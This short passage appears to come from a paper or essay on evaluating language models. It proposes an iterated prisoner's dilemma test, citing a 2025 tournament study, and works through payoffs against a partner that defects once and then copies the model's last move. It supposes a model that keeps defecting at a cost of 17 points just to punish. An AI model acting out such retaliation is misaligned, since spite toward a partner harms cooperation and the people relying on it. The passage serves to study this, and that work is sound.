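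Testing whether a model retaliates requires a game in which forgiving earns more points than punishing. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament with one version in which each round had a 5 percent chance of being the last, so no player could plan a final betrayal. An experimenter could add a partner that defects once and then copies the model's previous move. With the payoffs used above, and 1 point each for mutual defection, a model stuck in mutual defection would earn 10 points by defecting for ten more rounds. If it cooperated instead, it would earn nothing in the first round, when the partner copied its last defection, and 3 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 27 points. A model that understood this and still defected would be giving up 17 points to keep punishing, which a concern for its own score could not explain.
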